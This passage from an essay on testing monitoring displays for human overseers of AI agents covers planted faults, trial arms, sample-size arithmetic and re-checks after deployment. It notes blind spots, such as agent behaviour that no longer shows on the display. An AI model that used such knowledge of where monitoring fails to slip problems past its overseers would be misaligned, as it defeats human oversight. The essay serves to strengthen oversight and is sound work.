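Everything else should be the same in all three arms: the agents' model, instructions and permissions, the controls for pausing them, the hours of training, and the overseers' other work during the test. Software should block instant, irreversible actions in every arm. The arms must also have the same data available. If the display plots yen totals, the query tool must be able to report them, and whoever writes the alerts must have access to them.

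The people who build the display and write the alerts shouldn't know which faults will be planted. A designer who knew about the yen mistake would put yen in large figures at the top of the screen, and an alert writer who knew would write an alert that caught it every time. Somebody else should choose the faults, preferably from past incidents.

An approval queue makes the agents wait, so it is harder to keep them the same across arms. A fault set for 11:00 would arrive at an earlier stage of the job in the arm with the queue. The fault should instead start at a set point in the work, such as after a third of the payments.

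Each pair works two shifts. The first contains one planted fault and no questions. In the second, the pair watches recorded runs that freeze at random moments so that they can be asked for forecasts, and everyone knows that their answers to approval requests won't change the recording. The planted fault comes first because people who had already answered the questions would have learned to look for trouble. Durso and colleagues also ran their planted errors before their questions.

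Having every pair try all three arrangements would require fewer pairs, but after the first fault they would be watching for others. They might also carry habits from one arrangement to the next, as some developers did when they used ParallelPilot before Copilot alone.

The experimenter should name one main measure in advance, because different measures can give conflicting results. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, gave 16 controllers three kinds of support: paper strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, and a tool that predicted conflicts and let controllers try out plans. More automation generally lowered the controllers' measured awareness, but where experts saw a difference in performance, they rated it higher with more automation. Someone arguing for or against automation could therefore have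 picked the result that supported their view. For overseers, the best main measure is probably the share of planted faults they stop before harm occurs. The experimenter should report false interventions beside it.

### How many people it takes

The usual approximation for comparing two proportions is:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of faults caught in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of the assumed size.

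Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which can serve as the baseline. Detecting a doubling to 27.2% would take 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1980) / 0.0185, or about 134 people per arm and 402 in all. But the trial compares the display with both the queue and the query tool, so there are two chances of a false positive. A simple correction is to test each comparison at the 2.5% level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.24.

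| Faults caught rise from 13.6% to | People per arm | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 532 | 644 |
| 27.2% | 134 | 163 |
| 40.8% | 39 | 47 |

An overseer who catches 27.2% of the faults would still miss nearly three quarters of them, so a team might reasonably ignore any smaller improvement. The baseline comes from a different task, though, and should be replaced with one from a small pilot using the queue before the team settles on the numbers.

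These figures also hold only if each person's result is independent, which isn't the case when two people share a screen. Testing pairs requires 1 + *r* times as many people, where *r* is the correlation between partners' results. If *r* is 0.5, an arm of 134 people has to grow to 201. If partners always succeed or fail together, *r* is 1 and the arm needs 268 people, because each pair counts as one person.

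Few companies have that many overseers. A large developer could hire them, as Anthropic did for its study. A smaller team can get more data from each person by relying on forecasts, since an overseer can make dozens in one shift. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in average Brier scores at the 5% level still takes about 63 pairs per arm, so a company with ten overseers should use its own trial to find serious flaws in the display, not to prove that it works.

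### What spoils a trial

Short sessions are the most common weakness in these tests. The whole ParallelPilot session, for example, lasted 80 minutes and tested the tool's features together. Long and colleagues fairly called it a "design probe". A 20-minute test is too short to show whether a display still helps as vigilance declines over time. A full-shift test should place the fault early in some sessions and in the last hour in others.

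People also look more at anything new. A few weeks of ordinary use before the measured shifts would let some of the novelty wear off, but participants in all three arms need the same amount of practice. Otherwise, the trial will compare experienced users with beginners.

Trials nearly always present faults too often. In scalex.dev's browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two thirds of them. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, did far worse. We can't attribute the whole gap to frequency, because scalex.dev also warned its players about the threats and used different commands. But someone who expects trouble every third time is doing a different job from someone who expects it once a month. Adding faults lets a trial use fewer participants, but it makes the results less relevant to real oversight.

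Even one fault per shift is far more than most overseers see, and people who know they are in a trial will look for it. To limit this, a company can ask overseers to agree to occasional planted faults over several months, without telling them when the faults will occur or what kind they will be. At the end, it should ask overseers what they suspected and check whether those who guessed did better.

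The three-arm trial also tests several features together if its display is continuous, shared and ecological. Testing every combination of the three would need eight arms. It makes more sense to test the whole display first and test its features separately only if it works, starting with the most expensive one. To test sharing, a follow-up could give half the pairs the shared display and the other half the same display on private screens.

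### Checking again after months of use

A display that passes its trial may stop helping overseers months later. They may have stopped looking at it, or the agents may have changed so that their problems no longer show on it. These causes need different fixes, and a drop in the number of faults caught doesn't show which one is responsible.

Recorded runs can help show whether a decline in forecasting comes from the overseers or the display. At launch, the company sets aside recordings that no overseer has seen. Every few months, overseers make forecasts on some of these and on recordings of the current agents. If they do worse on both, their habits or skills have probably slipped, and they may need practice or different duties. If they do worse only on the new recordings, the display probably no longer fits the agents. The company should compare each score with the usual rate of trouble in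 that set, because newer agents may fail less often, which could raise raw scores even if overseers forecast no better.

Recordings can't show whether overseers still look at the display during ordinary work. To find out, the company has to keep planting faults in test jobs that run alongside the real ones. With ten overseers and one fault each a month, it would have 30 results after a quarter. If overseers caught 27% of the faults, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points after a quarter and about 8 after a year. A small team could therefore notice a large drop in the catch rate within months but might miss a slow decline for a year or more.

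When the agents get a new model, tool, permission or kind of job, the team shouldn't wait for the next scheduled check. Before involving any overseers, it can replay its old faults with the new agents, just to see whether the warning signs still appear on the screen. Suppose the new agents store temporary files on a rented server instead of the local disk. The disk line would stay flat while the server filled up, and even a well-practised overseer couldn't spot the problem from the display.
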